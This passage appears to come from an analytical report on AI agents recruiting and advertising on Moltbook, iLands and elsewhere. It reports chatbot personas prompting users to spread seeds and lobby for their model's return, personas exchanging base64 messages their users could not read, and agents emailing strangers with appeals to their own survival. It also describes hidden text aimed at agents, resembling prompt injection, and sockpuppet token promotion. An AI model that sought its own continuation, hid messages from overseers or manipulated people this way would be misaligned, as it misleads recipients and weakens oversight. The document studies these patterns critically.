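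The planted greetings of 31 January couldn't have spread this way even if every agent had obeyed them. They contained instructions to upvote and follow, and an agent that upvotes a post doesn't repeat its instructions to anyone. At most, the votes would have moved the original posts higher up the page. Planted text that also included an instruction to repost it could spread, because every agent that obeyed would pass it on. 10a Labs found posts designed to force reposts, but left the study of how such instructions travel between agents to future research.

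### People who post for a chatbot

An agent can offer to pay a person to do something. A one-off job isn't recruitment by the definition used here, but it would be if the person were hired to bring in other people or agreed to follow the agent's instructions from then on. None of the projects that Astral Codex Ten lists involves agents recruiting people through paid work. The closest is ClawTasks, a job market for agents. It is modelled on TaskRabbit, where people hire one another for odd jobs.

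The better-documented cases involve no money, and the recruiters weren't agents in the strict sense. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners had begun to post on behalf of a chatbot. The chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, had taken on a persona that claimed to have awakened. It had no account or tools for posting, so its user copied its messages to Reddit and sometimes copied the replies back. Two personas could therefore converse through their users. Lopez calls these personas Spiral Personas, after the symbol that most of them dwell on.

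These personas may spread in two ways. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot, so posting one on a forum can bring in new people. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half worked, even on the newer ChatGPT 5. A "spore" is a longer description of one particular persona, which lets its user restart it later or move it to another company's model. It mostly keeps an existing persona going, unless the user publishes it.

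In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update from March 2026, Lopez reports that in about 30% of the cases, users went beyond posting and started a project, such as spreading seeds, founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights. She also quotes from an exchange between two personas in base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish but that any computer can decode. The exchange contained a plan with a section headed "Recruitment". New members would get a one-page introduction, and their first task would be to paste a seed into several AI systems and report back. For publicity, the plan called for three posts a day on X, a daily comment on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium.

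Lopez reports only the plan and gives no sign that anyone carried it out. She presumes that the users who were passing the messages along no longer knew what was in them. If so, they could hardly have been recruited to the plan, because they couldn't read it.

She recorded 115 cases. When a reader asked how many there were in all, she guessed between 2,000 and the tens of thousands, and said she wasn't very organised about collecting the data. The 115 cases are good evidence that the pattern exists, but the larger figures are an impression, as is her view that most of the relationships harm the user. One reader objected to the claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic, and the post now says they "seem parasitic in nature to me".

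Readers also disagreed about who was recruiting whom. One suggested that users believe they are helping a fellow being in trouble, which would make their participation voluntary but misguided. Another compared the chatbot to a convex mirror that enlarges whatever the user brings to it. Lopez replied to the first reader that altruism is only part of the explanation, because the personas also feed users' sense of importance, and that a willing user can still be harmed. By the definition used here, a persona recruits its user if it asks for help spreading its message and the user, who is free to refuse, agrees. The Reddit posts seldom show whether the user or the persona suggested posting. Finding out would require the full conversations, which another reader asked to see.

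It is also unclear whether many of the personas spread from person to person. CivAI says that they usually seemed to appear spontaneously, without a seed. Lopez dates the boom to the beginning of April 2025 and suspects that OpenAI's 27 March update to GPT-4o triggered it. If one model was producing the same persona for thousands of users at once, cases would have multiplied even without recruitment.

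The decline fits that explanation fairly well. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a LessWrong essay that applies the biology of parasites to these personas, argues that new cases stopped forming at scale once the model was gone. On this view, the personas were specific to GPT-4o and never really moved to other models. However, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. People also lose interest in most things they post about, so some of the accounts would have stopped anyway. Seeds may also work less well on newer models, which would reduce spread from person to person at the same time.

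*Persona Parasitology* proposes a test for strong selection among the personas. If they compete to be copied, they should split into varieties suited to different audiences, such as people who want to get rich quickly. If they still looked much the same in late 2026, with the same mysticism and the same sort of user, that would count against strong selection. A shared symbol isn't enough to show that one persona descends from another. One reader noticed that an agent calling for private messaging on Moltbook signed its posts with the alchemical sign for fire, which the Spiral Personas often use. The agent might have picked up the sign from a seed, but its model could equally have learned it in training, or its operator might have liked it.

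The people who posted for GPT-4o had one visible success, the model's return after a campaign by its users. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that he had received quite a few messages asking for it back, many of them "clearly written by 4o". These messages may have come from people the chatbot had recruited to lobby for its survival, but users who missed the model also had their own reasons to want it back and were used to letting it write for them.

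## Promotion aimed at other agents

Promotion is content meant to get people or agents to buy, install, fund or follow something. Unlike recruitment, it doesn't require them to join a group or pass the message on. Agents can promote things to people, but on Moltbook the readers are often other agents, some of which can install software or spend money.

An agent's post about a product can be a sincere recommendation, promotion or a transaction. Suppose an agent called Heron writes that a backup skill called SafeCopy rescued its memory file. If Heron has used the skill and would stop praising it if it failed, the post is a sincere recommendation. If Heron's operator makes SafeCopy and has told the agent to mention it in every thread, the post is promotion, even if every word is true. If SafeCopy's maker pays the operator for the post, it is also a paid advertisement. If Heron instead posts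 a line of code that orders ten SafeCopy licences, the post is a public transaction, and only the seller's software needs to be able to read it.

A researcher could test Heron's sincerity by breaking the skill and seeing whether the praise stops. A similar test could help show whether eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for its operator's messaging app, would have praised a rival's app as warmly. If so, its posts were closer to a recommendation than they looked.

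### Readers that can install and pay

An agent may be able to read about a skill, fetch it and run it in a single visit, whereas a person who sees an advertisement usually acts on it later, if at all. Advertising to agents can therefore work even if posts rarely have a lasting effect on them, though repeating a brand name for months probably does little.

An advertisement's effect depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read and post can repeat the message or mention it to its operator. An agent that can install software can do damage without spending anything, because a harmful skill may be free. If it has a wallet, it can also pay, up to any limit its operator has set. Agents on iLands would be spending the credits they need to keep running.

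Advertising to agents is also harder to separate from prompt injection. A person can ignore a slogan like "Install SafeCopy now", but a badly protected agent may treat it as an instruction. The advertiser can hide the text from people, so an operator looking at the same page doesn't see what the agent read.

### Truth Terminal

In the best-known early case of an AI promoting a financial product, the buyers were human. In June 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, opened an X account called Truth Terminal. A language model wrote its posts. Ayrey had trained the model further, partly on conversations in which copies of Claude invented a mock religion around an obscene old internet meme. The account posted crude jokes, complaints about its captivity and frequent references to the meme. Ayrey checked posts before they were published, so the account wasn't fully autonomous.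 In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

On 10 October 2024, an anonymous person created a crypto token named after the meme, Goatseus Maximus or GOAT, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. GOAT was a memecoin, a token with no business behind it, whose price depends on how many people want to own it. In November its market value passed $1 billion. People had sent GOAT to a wallet linked to Truth Terminal's account, and those tokens were worth at least $1 million on paper. The price later fell by more than 90%, so anyone who bought near the top and held on lost nearly all the money they put in.

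The buyers traded through pseudonymous wallets, so it is impossible to tell how many bought because of a post rather than because the price was rising. The posts surely helped, since the story of an AI with its own religion was most of what GOAT had to offer. But a stranger launched the token, and Ayrey could have withheld the endorsements. Truth Terminal is a good precedent for an AI account influencing how people spend their money, but it is a poor one for agents selling to other agents.

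### Minting a token by posting

On Moltbook, agents could claim tokens just by posting. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, examined 2,194,643 posts from 27 January to 29 March, with extensive help from an autonomous AI assistant. Of these, 1,378,864 (62.8%) were token transactions and the other 815,779 were discourse, meaning posts in ordinary language. Nearly all the transactions were commands to mint, or claim newly created units of a token. A typical one reads:

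`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | mbc-20 | The protocol, or set of rules, for reading the command |
| op | mint | The operation, here a claim to new units; the others create a token, link an agent to a wallet, or transfer units |
| tick | CLAW | The ticker, a short name for the token |
| amt | 100 | The number of units claimed |

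The units go to whichever agent posts the command, and agents claim them without paying, so the command specifies no recipient or price. Outside developers adapted the protocol from a similar one for Bitcoin. Moltbook itself does not process the command. An outside website scans Moltbook for these posts and records what each agent has claimed. An agent that links a wallet can then collect its units as ordinary tokens on Base, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain.

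A minting command is addressed to the website that counts the claims rather than to other agents, so it is not promotion. Only 8.2% of the transactions received a comment, compared with 61.3% of the discursive posts. Moltbook counts both as posts, so Ayan argues that the site's totals greatly overstate how much agents talk to each other.

Still, more than a million such posts may have advertised the tokens by accident. Transactions made up 66% of the posts in the general submolt, so an agent that fetched the newest posts there would often have seen the same few tickers. It might have copied them, as agents on the German wiki copied each other's names for things. But Ayan attributes the spread of minting to operators who configured their agents to take part, which would mean that the operators, rather than the agents, had to be persuaded.

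Only 6,362 agents posted both transactions and discourse. That is 3.7% of the agents that posted anything, or 3.6% if agents that only commented are included. Another 109,959 posted only transactions. These agents can't have done much to promote the tokens, at least in their posts, because they never wrote a sentence about them.

The small group of agents that posted both minting and discourse tended to move towards discourse. Among the 2,436 that were active for at least a week, 59.1% posted a larger share of discourse in the second half of their activity and 19.0% posted a smaller share. Ayan suggests that operators may have started with minting, which takes little effort, and later given their agents something else to do, or that minting became less rewarding. But the agents' shift may simply reflect a site-wide trend. Minting surged across the site in February and then fell, and by March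 the two kinds of post were appearing at similar daily rates. This decline also means that "mostly not a platform" describes the two months as a whole much better than the end of that period.

### One command under 136 names

Zhang and colleagues found one CLAW minting command posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names during Moltbook's first nine days. They call it the largest coordinated operation in their data and the clearest case of financial manipulation on the site. If they are right, one operator used these names to look like many independent agents.

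The repeated text is weak evidence for that. Anyone who wants to mint the same amount of CLAW has to post the same command, so the 136 names could have belonged to strangers following the same instructions.

There is good reason to suspect that some operators ran many accounts, though. Moltbook's public limit of one post every half hour applies to each account, so an operator with more accounts can post more often. One account would need about 50 days to post the command 2,411 times, while 136 accounts sharing the posts evenly would need about nine hours.

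Zhang and colleagues also looked for other signs of a shared operator, and reported that 3,734 agents (13.7%) showed at least one. The signs aren't equally convincing:

- **Numbered names.** The largest family had 141 accounts called "coalition_node_" followed by a number. Independent operators are very unlikely to have picked those names.
- **Shared hours.** The researchers divided time into ten-minute windows and compared when pairs of agents were active. The closest pair overlapped in 61 of 64 windows. That is striking, but two agents with the same heartbeat schedule could also overlap a lot.
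- **Duplicate posts.** These include the minting commands, so the measure counts people who merely used the same protocol.
- **Replies to oneself.** An agent that comments on its own post doesn't need a second account to do it.

The 13.7% could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, because a careful operator would choose unrelated names and stagger the schedules.

Zerhoudi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing the noise on Moltbook to many separate people who each run a single agent without much care. They found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent. But Moltbook allows only one agent per X account, so the figure mostly confirms that the site applied this rule, and someone with 136 X accounts would look like 136 people.

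The minting rush was busiest on 9 February, when 73,750 agents posted for the first time, according to Ayan. That is 43% of all the agents that posted in the two months. A few operators may have created accounts in bulk, or many people may have heard about the free tokens at once.

Wallets would be better evidence of common ownership than names. An agent has to link a wallet before it can collect its tokens, and transfers on Base are public. If the tokens claimed by 136 agents ended up in one wallet, the agents almost certainly had one owner. Finding them in 136 wallets with no transactions between them would make a single owner less likely, but wouldn't rule it out. Wallets are not among the four signs that Zhang and colleagues used.

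### What low scores say about crypto posts

The 2,411 commands received an average score of 1.3. This low score doesn't show that the scheme failed, because a minting command produces tokens whether or not anyone upvotes it.

Zhang and colleagues also report that posts with crypto keywords averaged 34.3 points, compared with 96.3 for other posts, and they read the low scores as a sign of some resistance from the community. Both averages are shaky because the keyword list included "MOLT", which is also part of the site's name, so a post about Moltbook itself could be counted as crypto. "MOLT" appears in 44,094 of the 76,359 posts they counted as crypto.

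The average score for posts without crypto keywords depends heavily on a few extreme scores. Four posts in the data have about 2.77 million points between them, on a site where voting had a known flaw. If all four are among the 61,126 posts without crypto keywords, they account for 45 of that group's average of 96.3 points, and the average without them is about 51. Crypto posts would still score lower, but the gap would shrink from 62 points to 17. Crypto posts also received more comments than other posts, 4.5 on average compared with 3.4, which could mean that they annoyed readers or that bots were replying to them.

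### Accounts that were advertisements

Promotion in ordinary language is harder to count than minting. Zerhoudi and colleagues put 16.9% of about 2.5 million posts and comments in a promotion category that covers project showcases, announcements and recruitment. Their category is broader than promotion as defined here, because an agent can announce that it has finished a project without asking anyone to use it. Working from 44,376 posts that people had labelled, software assigned each post or comment to the category whose examples it most resembled.

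The same software rated 19.2% of the promotional items as malicious, a label that includes scams and instructions for abuse, compared with 48.5% of items about economics, such as tokens and deals. If the labels are roughly right, talk about money on Moltbook was more often malicious than announcements of new projects.

Some of the best-connected accounts on the site were promotional. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* mapped who commented on or replied to whom among 22,021 agents up to 4 February. FinallyOffline, which belonged to a culture magazine of the same name, reached the most agents, writing to 16,766 of them (76%). Editor-in-Chief, which described itself as the magazine's "AI editorial voice", came second with 13,798. Together the two accounts made about one in seven of the connections between agents.

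FinallyOffline approached 16,766 agents, but the figures in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* imply that only 113 agents ever commented on its posts or replied to its comments. That is a very low response even for Moltbook, where agents rarely answer anyone. The magazine covers fashion, music and art, which agents have little use for, so its comments may have been meant for people reading Moltbook.

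By contrast, MoltReg, which promoted a tool that helps agents and developers use Moltbook, wrote to only 141 agents while 873 wrote to it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* takes accounts like this as evidence that agents gain influence by being useful. That may be true of MoltReg, which at least offered something its readers could use, but the comments don't show whether any of those 873 agents installed the tool or whether it worked.

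Token services advertised directly to agents. TipJarBot, which wrote to 1,730 agents, offered a way to tip them in a token called MOLT. Another account, onboardrbot, wrote to 1,555 agents and offered to help them launch tokens, with the slogan "One bot. One token." To take up either offer, an agent would need a wallet or an operator willing to provide one. Both accounts rank among the network's most important go-betweens, but that ranking closely follows how many agents an account has written to (the correlation is 0.875), so an account can rank highly by spamming.

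### Whether posts moved real money

Zerhoudi and colleagues searched Moltbook's posts and comments for crypto addresses, the strings of characters that people send tokens to, and checked them against public transaction records.

| Blockchain | Different addresses on Moltbook | With at least one transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 12,470 | 3,529 (28%) |
| Solana | 19,664 | 1,169 (6%) |
| Bitcoin | 230 | 34 (15%) |

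A transaction shows that somebody has used an address, but it doesn't show that a post on Moltbook caused anyone to pay. Zerhoudi and colleagues leave open whether the posts led to payments. In a small random sample, they found little sign of a link, and in several cases the transactions came well before the post. An operator might have pasted in a wallet that was already years old. Agents also posted addresses simply to register their wallets, without asking for money.

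The transaction records can also miss some effects. A minted token stays in the outside website's accounts until its owner collects it, so an agent could mint thousands of units without leaving a trace on any blockchain. An agent that reads an advertisement may also tell its operator, who buys the token through an exchange days later.

A better study would compare payments into an address in the days before and after it first appeared on Moltbook, and track similar addresses that never appeared there over the same days. If payments rose only for the advertised addresses, the posts probably had an effect. The evidence so far comes from a small sample and suggests that the posts have had little effect.

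### A notice that only agents would read

In October 2026, Swarmchasers, a group of researchers who met at an AI hackathon, advertised a service to agents and got replies. The group had been following agents that kept trying to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service in China. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that a typical task was to find out which entrance of a place such as Chengdu Zoo most Amap users choose.

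Swarmchasers counted 2,818 attempts by the agents between 28 September and 8 October, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Most of them failed or returned login screens, blank results or pages meant to stop bots, which made the agents a likely audience for an offer of help.

The investigators published a first account of the activity on 4 October and then noticed signs that some of the agents had found it. So, as TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* describes, they edited a website to include text that human visitors couldn't see. The text described a messaging service that took questions from agents. Some of its claims were false, including that the service had already helped other agents and could connect agents with an assistant able to control a computer. Messages began to arrive on 7 October, and the investigators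 replied and asked the agents about their work.

This promotion was aimed only at agents, and it was misleading, although the service did exist in a way because the investigators answered questions. One agent wrote "Thanks again for your help!" after checking that six location labels matched results it had obtained independently. Another explained that its task was to check map information, then refused to reveal more about its system for security reasons.

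The notice also resembles prompt injection, because the investigators hid it where only agents were likely to read it. Unlike prompt injection, it invited agents to ask for help and left them free to carry on without it. Even so, an agent that accepted a similar offer from someone with worse intentions could reveal details of its task or receive false answers.

The replies are good evidence that an advertisement can get agents to contact a stranger. They don't show what share of the agents that saw the notice responded, or whether the false claims made any difference. The investigators could have found out by showing some agents an honest notice and others the exaggerated one. These agents were also stuck on a task, and an agent with no problem to solve might have ignored both notices.

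The investigators traced the agents to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong but couldn't identify the models. Two days after they published their full report, Tencent's AI unit, Hunyuan, acknowledged the activity in a post on X. It said the agents were part of an evaluation of other companies' models, not its own, and that "some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior". It also said that its review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, and that it was tightening network access and monitoring. The Indian Express describes this as apparently the first time a major Chinese company has acknowledged rogue behaviour by agents. Only Tencent can say which models answered the notice and what the agents' instructions allowed them to tell a stranger.

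## Agents asking people for money, work and attention

In August and September 2026, AI agents emailed journalists, academics and small companies to ask for paid work, often saying they needed the money to keep running. Most of the emails came from iLands, the platform where agents pay for their own computation. PawLogic, the company behind iLands, opened it to the public on 27 July. PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, is a former executive at ByteDance, which created TikTok.

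### A balance that runs down

After downloading the free iLands app, a person describes and names the agent they want, which comes with a starting balance of credits. The agent uses credits whenever it reasons, sends a message or uses a tool. iLands calls these credits "tokens", but they are neither crypto tokens nor the units of text that a language model processes.

Tang gave the main figures in a post on X. About 1,000 credits buy a dollar's worth of computation. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, and the average agent spends about 230 a day. When the balance reaches zero, the agent enters "Deep Rest", and someone can then pay to revive it.

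At the average spending rate of 230 credits a day, an agent with no income lasts 13 days on the smallest starting balance, 3,000 credits, and 43 days on the largest. A $20 sale would add 20,000 credits, enough for 87 more days, if the whole price went into the agent's balance. The operator could also pay the average agent's costs, 23 cents a day or about $7 a month.

Agents that try hard to earn money may spend it much faster than they earn it. For *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* ("How to kill an AI agent in less than two weeks", 2026), a reporter at the Croatian business magazine Lider created two agents. One of them, Lelo, started on 1 October with 5,000 credits and offered jokes and caricatures. In 11 days it earned 1,050 credits and spent 6,050, or 550 a day. One caricature, of a user and her cats, sold for 250 credits (25 cents). Reactivating Lelo would cost at least 3,000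 credits, or about $3.

Agents can sell to one another on iLands, but these sales can't keep all of them running, because they only move credits between agents, while computation uses credits up. When Tang gave his figures, iLands had more than 27,000 agents, which would have used about 6.2 million credits a day, worth $6,200. That money has to come from PawLogic, the operators or outsiders. Tang said PawLogic was covering much of the cost.

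According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), some agents formed a group called Sanctuary during the three-week beta test and pooled credits to rescue others that were about to run out. When the platform limited daily transfers, the group began recording IOUs. Sanctuary could decide which agents kept running, but it could buy only as much computation as its members' credits covered.

### The September emails

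Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received more than a dozen pitches from AI agents in three days, most asking for around $25. One agent, called Leo Ashford, had found a mistake in the poem on Smith's "page not found" screen and offered to do more research of that kind. Smith, a freelancer, wrote in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that the agents were after his job.

Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists other offers. One agent offered to fact-check an article for $20. Another said it was watching surveillance cameras exposed on the internet and offered to describe what happened, for a fee. A third asked for payment to explain what an AI agent is. Some pitches were better targeted. An agent called Razzlo offered DB Pro, which makes database software, a $20 report on its competitors within 48 hours. DB Pro complained about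 the email but couldn't fault the targeting.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in the week after 9 September. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. Some arrived within half an hour of each other. Sebo later told Nature that he had received more than 50 in one week, according to Mint (2026).

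Nature also spoke to Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology, whom an agent had asked for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent said it was an AI and promised not to share the data, but Barnett refused because the data were sensitive and he didn't know where they would end up. Another agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, a portrait for $20 and described the payment as vital to its survival.

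The agents didn't need to coordinate to fill Sebo's inbox. Many of them run on the same few models, and a model asked to find someone interested in the lives of AI agents is likely to suggest the same well-known people. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) similarly supposes that the agents writing to him learned from their training data that he is the person to contact about computer security, since plenty of humans write to him too. Publicity may attract more messages. Fast Company reports that after the philosopher Henry Shevlin posted about an email from an agent, other agents that had seen the post wrote to him with follow-up questions.

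Agents from iLands also wrote to people who run servers on Mastodon, a social network of independently managed sites. TecnoAndroid's *iLands* describes a message in which an agent called Ren introduced itself as a few-days-old AI agent that wrote intimate articles about real places.

Around the same time, Mastodon administrators were blocking a flood of automated sign-ups. One blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours on 10 September, according to IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026). The moderator of a server called The Wandering Shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), found Smith's article about iLands while looking into sign-up spam on other servers. But the published accounts don't establish that iLands agents were behind the sign-ups, or that Ren wrote to administrators because a server had turned it away.

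### More agents, few known sales

Tang's figure of 27,000 agents was circulating by 10 September. The count on iLands' website was above 81,000 on 25 September, according to Mint, and above 89,000 in early October, according to Dagens PS (2026). Lider later reported more than 90,000. By 23 October, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* put the number of active agents at 77,508. That count excludes agents in Deep Rest, so the fall may mean many of September's new agents had run out of credits. The timing fits an agent lifespan of 13 to 43 days, but iLands may also have changed how it counts.

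More agents are also posting on X. In mid-September the Russian technology site iXBT reported a company figure of more than 700 agents with accounts there. By 23 October, 5,210 had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X at least once. The second figure includes agents that did so once and then stopped, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

Much less is known about what the agents earn. iLands presents 20 featured agents on its home page and gives dollar amounts for five of them:

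| Agent | What it sold, according to iLands | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Kristie Hart | Work on a client's local visibility | $105 |
| Miya | Rights to a series of two songs | $100 |
| Arden | A history of the Hoosac Tunnel | $25 |
| Colin Grigson | A bassline for someone else's song | $25 |
| Aria Darklight | A Dungeons & Dragons adventure | $20 |

Another featured agent, Pip, wrote to Shevlin and got a paid commission, though iLands doesn't state the fee. The five known amounts add up to $275. If 77,508 agents each used 230 credits a day, $275 would keep the whole network running for about 22 minutes. The company chose these examples and there may be many other sales, but it presumably included its most impressive ones.

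Reports from outside the company are less positive. One agent asked the Long Island Advance, a local newspaper, for $75 for a 700-word article. On 29 September, the agent noted that it had earned nothing and had resources for five more days. All of Lelo's income came from one user it had chatted with for days.

### No directive, but a reason to write

Tang apologised to Sebo on X and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". As far as the published reports show, PawLogic hasn't let outsiders check this, but the experience of Lider's reporter provides some support. Her other agent, Kaja, emailed two Slovenian companies on its own initiative and offered to design a sign for their security cameras. The reporter ran the agent, so she knew what she had asked it to do, and she later apologised to both companies. Kaja's emails were unforeseen by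 the grades of autonomy used above.

Other operators may have been more involved. An agent called Valdris asked the games site Rascal to announce its Dungeons & Dragons adventure, which it was selling for 2,500 credits, or $2.50. In *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, Codega (2026) thinks the agent's user, Maltrix, probably told it to write and market the adventure. That wouldn't contradict Tang if he only meant that nobody had organised the emails across the platform.

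Smith objects to the way iLands works rather than to any orders given to the agents. He wrote that they were hustling to keep themselves running. Tang replies that PawLogic "didn't invent token scarcity", because computation costs money. But PawLogic chose to make the agents find that money. It could have charged operators a monthly fee, as many software companies do. Instead it gave each agent a balance that runs out, a way to email strangers and the chance to be paid by them. The launch announcement calls scarcity "a natural constraint rather than a forced script" and presents work for outside clients as part of the design. The company also records agents' outside income through a programme called First Paycheck.

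Tang and Smith may both be right, since agents could have had a reason to send the emails without anyone ordering them to. If a company tells thousands of agents that they will stop unless they earn money, some will predictably look for customers. Lijin Chen, a co-founder, told Nature that the company hadn't expected agents to seek research collaborations. It is easy to believe that the company didn't foresee those particular requests, but harder to believe that it didn't foresee cold emails in general.

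### Emails from agents with nothing to earn

Agents have also emailed strangers for reasons other than money. AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage, began in April 2025 by giving four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money as they could for charity. In December their goal was "Do random acts of kindness!", according to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*. The agents used a Google account to email thank-you notes to programmers and teachers they had never met.

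One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. It thanked him for his contributions to computing and was signed "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village". Pike was furious, and Willison, who investigated how the email came about, sympathised with him. Nobody had told the agents to use email, but they had an open-ended goal and a tool for reaching strangers with little effort, so writing to people was an obvious way to pursue the goal.

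This weakens the simplest argument against iLands, that its agents send unsolicited emails only because they have to earn. Some would probably still write to Sebo about consciousness if they didn't need credits. But the AI Village agents sent thanks, while most of the iLands agents that wrote to Sebo asked for money. The need to earn probably affected what they asked for, and it gave them a reason to keep asking after the first emails failed.

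An agent with a more explicit target wrote to Schneier that it had a crypto wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It said its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human. A few lines of instructions from an operator can therefore create the same pressure as iLands.

PawLogic could measure how much the pressure matters by giving a random thousand of its new agents free computation for a month and leaving their other settings alone. It could then compare how many strangers these agents and ordinary agents emailed.

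### What a pitch costs each side

Nobody has published the cost of sending an iLands pitch, so the calculation needs an assumption. Lelo spent 6,050 credits over 178 transactions, or about 34 each. If finding a recipient, reading their website and writing to them count as three transactions, an email costs roughly 100 credits, or 10 cents. The break-even rate is then

*cost per email ÷ income per sale = $0.10 ÷ $20 = 0.5%*

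An agent that makes one $20 sale for every 200 emails covers the cost of its pitches, leaving aside the cost of doing the work. If one in four people who reply goes on to buy, the agent needs replies to 2% of its emails. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost:

| Assumed cost per email | Emails one $20 sale pays for | Break-even sales rate | Recipients' time, at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
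| 10 credits (1 cent) | 2,000 | 0.05% | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 100 credits (10 cents) | 200 | 0.5% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 500 credits (50 cents) | 40 | 2.5% | 20 minutes |

Even if agents broke even on average, most would run out of credits before selling anything, while a few would earn enough to offset those losses. At 100 credits per email, a starting balance of 3,000 pays for at most 30 emails. If each email has a 0.5% chance of leading to a sale, the chance of at least one sale is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. With 10,000 credits, it is 39%.

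On these assumptions, recipients lose more than senders spend. If a recipient's time is worth $30 an hour, half a minute is worth 25 cents, two and a half times what the agent spends per email. For each $20 sale, the 200 recipients lose $50 worth of time in total. Half a minute may be too low an estimate for a pitch like Razzlo's, because an email that discusses the recipient's own work takes longer to recognise as spam.

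The agent's operator may have spent nothing, because PawLogic provides the starting balance that pays for the first pitches. An operator who loses interest can let the balance run out.

### Appeals to survival

*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a preteen child. Yun wrote to the news site Futurism, "I run on an internal token budget that drains with every action ..." The article reports that Yun had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and that its listing had received no orders in 26 days.

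The truth of Yun's claim doesn't depend on whether Yun feels anything. Its balance was probably falling, and the agent would stop at zero. But "survival" suggests that it would be gone for good, when Deep Rest keeps its memory and someone could wake it for about $3, which its operator could pay at any time. An agent whose operator has lost interest is worse off because it can't earn anything while it is at rest.

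The appeal gives people a reason to pay that has nothing to do with the work. Someone who doesn't need a $20 portrait may still buy one to keep the artist going. This undermines one of PawLogic's main arguments for iLands. In the launch announcement, Tang contrasts benchmarks with an economy, which "tells you whether anyone paid". He calls that signal noisy but anchored in real value. If people pay because they feel sorry for the agent, their payments are weak evidence of the quality of its work.

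The strangers who wrote about these emails were mostly irritated. Tangermann called the messages panhandling, and Codega called the adventure "utter garbage". They are a poor sample of recipients because journalists get many pitches, and someone who sent an agent money is unlikely to write an article about it.

The appeal may work better on people who already know the agent than on those who hear it secondhand. Lider's reporter begged people she knew to sign up with a code that would help keep her agent active, but some colleagues, some friends and even her brother didn't. Meanwhile, Kaja sent her messages such as "I'm not asking for anything, just counting". She knew the agents were programs she could restart for a few dollars, but she still wondered what she could have done differently. According to Lider, iLands makes its money from people who become attached to their agents and maintain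 them. An appeal that annoys a stranger may therefore matter less to PawLogic than one that persuades an operator to top up.

Agents could cheaply test whether a sentence about survival increases sales. They could email the same offer at the same price to a few thousand strangers and include the sentence in a random half of the emails. If that half led to more sales, the sentence would be the reason.

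### Unsubscribing and limits

After the complaints, PawLogic added an unsubscribe link. Koebler confirmed by 15 September that recipients could use it to stop one sender's emails or all emails from iLands. Tang said the company was still reviewing three other controls: limits on how many emails agents send, checks to stop several agents from approaching the same person, and a way to make agents stop contacting someone. Chen later told Nature that iLands had anti-spam filters and platform rules, but couldn't guarantee they would always prevent malicious behaviour.

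An unsubscribe link only helps after the first email has arrived. The reporter created Kaja around 17 September, after the link was in place, and Kaja still wrote to two companies that had never heard of it. The published reports don't give the number of emails iLands agents sent before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the total fell.

Some agents already hold back without being forced to. Yun didn't pitch to an outlet whose policy ruled out AI-written submissions. Valdris read the guidelines of another games site, EN World, learned that it didn't accept AI-generated work and sent it nothing. When Rascal turned the adventure down, Valdris recorded that "*Rascal News* said no today". But only Valdris has that note in its memory, so unless the platform shares refusals, every other agent can still make the same approach.

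A sending limit on each agent would do little for someone like Sebo. If 40 agents each wrote to him once, none would exceed even a limit of one email a day. A limit on how many emails each recipient gets would work much better. If iLands allowed its agents, as a group, only one first approach to the same person per week, Sebo would get one email instead of 40.

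## Why agents advertise, when they mislead and whether it works

An agent on iLands has an obvious reason to sell, because it stops running when its credits run out. Other agents promote things without needing the money. How an agent came to advertise something affects who profits and who can notice the advertising.

| How the agent comes to promote something | Who benefits | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
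| Its operator orders it | The operator | Anyone who can read the agent's files |
| Its budget depends on sales | The operator and the platform | The people it asks for money |
| Training or selection rewards engagement | Whoever runs the model, perhaps without asking for any particular claim | Someone who compares the model before and after |
| A sponsor's instruction sits in its prompt | The sponsor and the company it pays | The company, and users only if the agent tells them |
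| It repeats promotional text it has read | The author of the text | Someone with a log of what the agent read |

These reasons can overlap. Heron, the invented agent that praises a backup skill called SafeCopy, might be run by the skill's maker, hold a balance that grows with each sale and use a model that learned sales talk in training.

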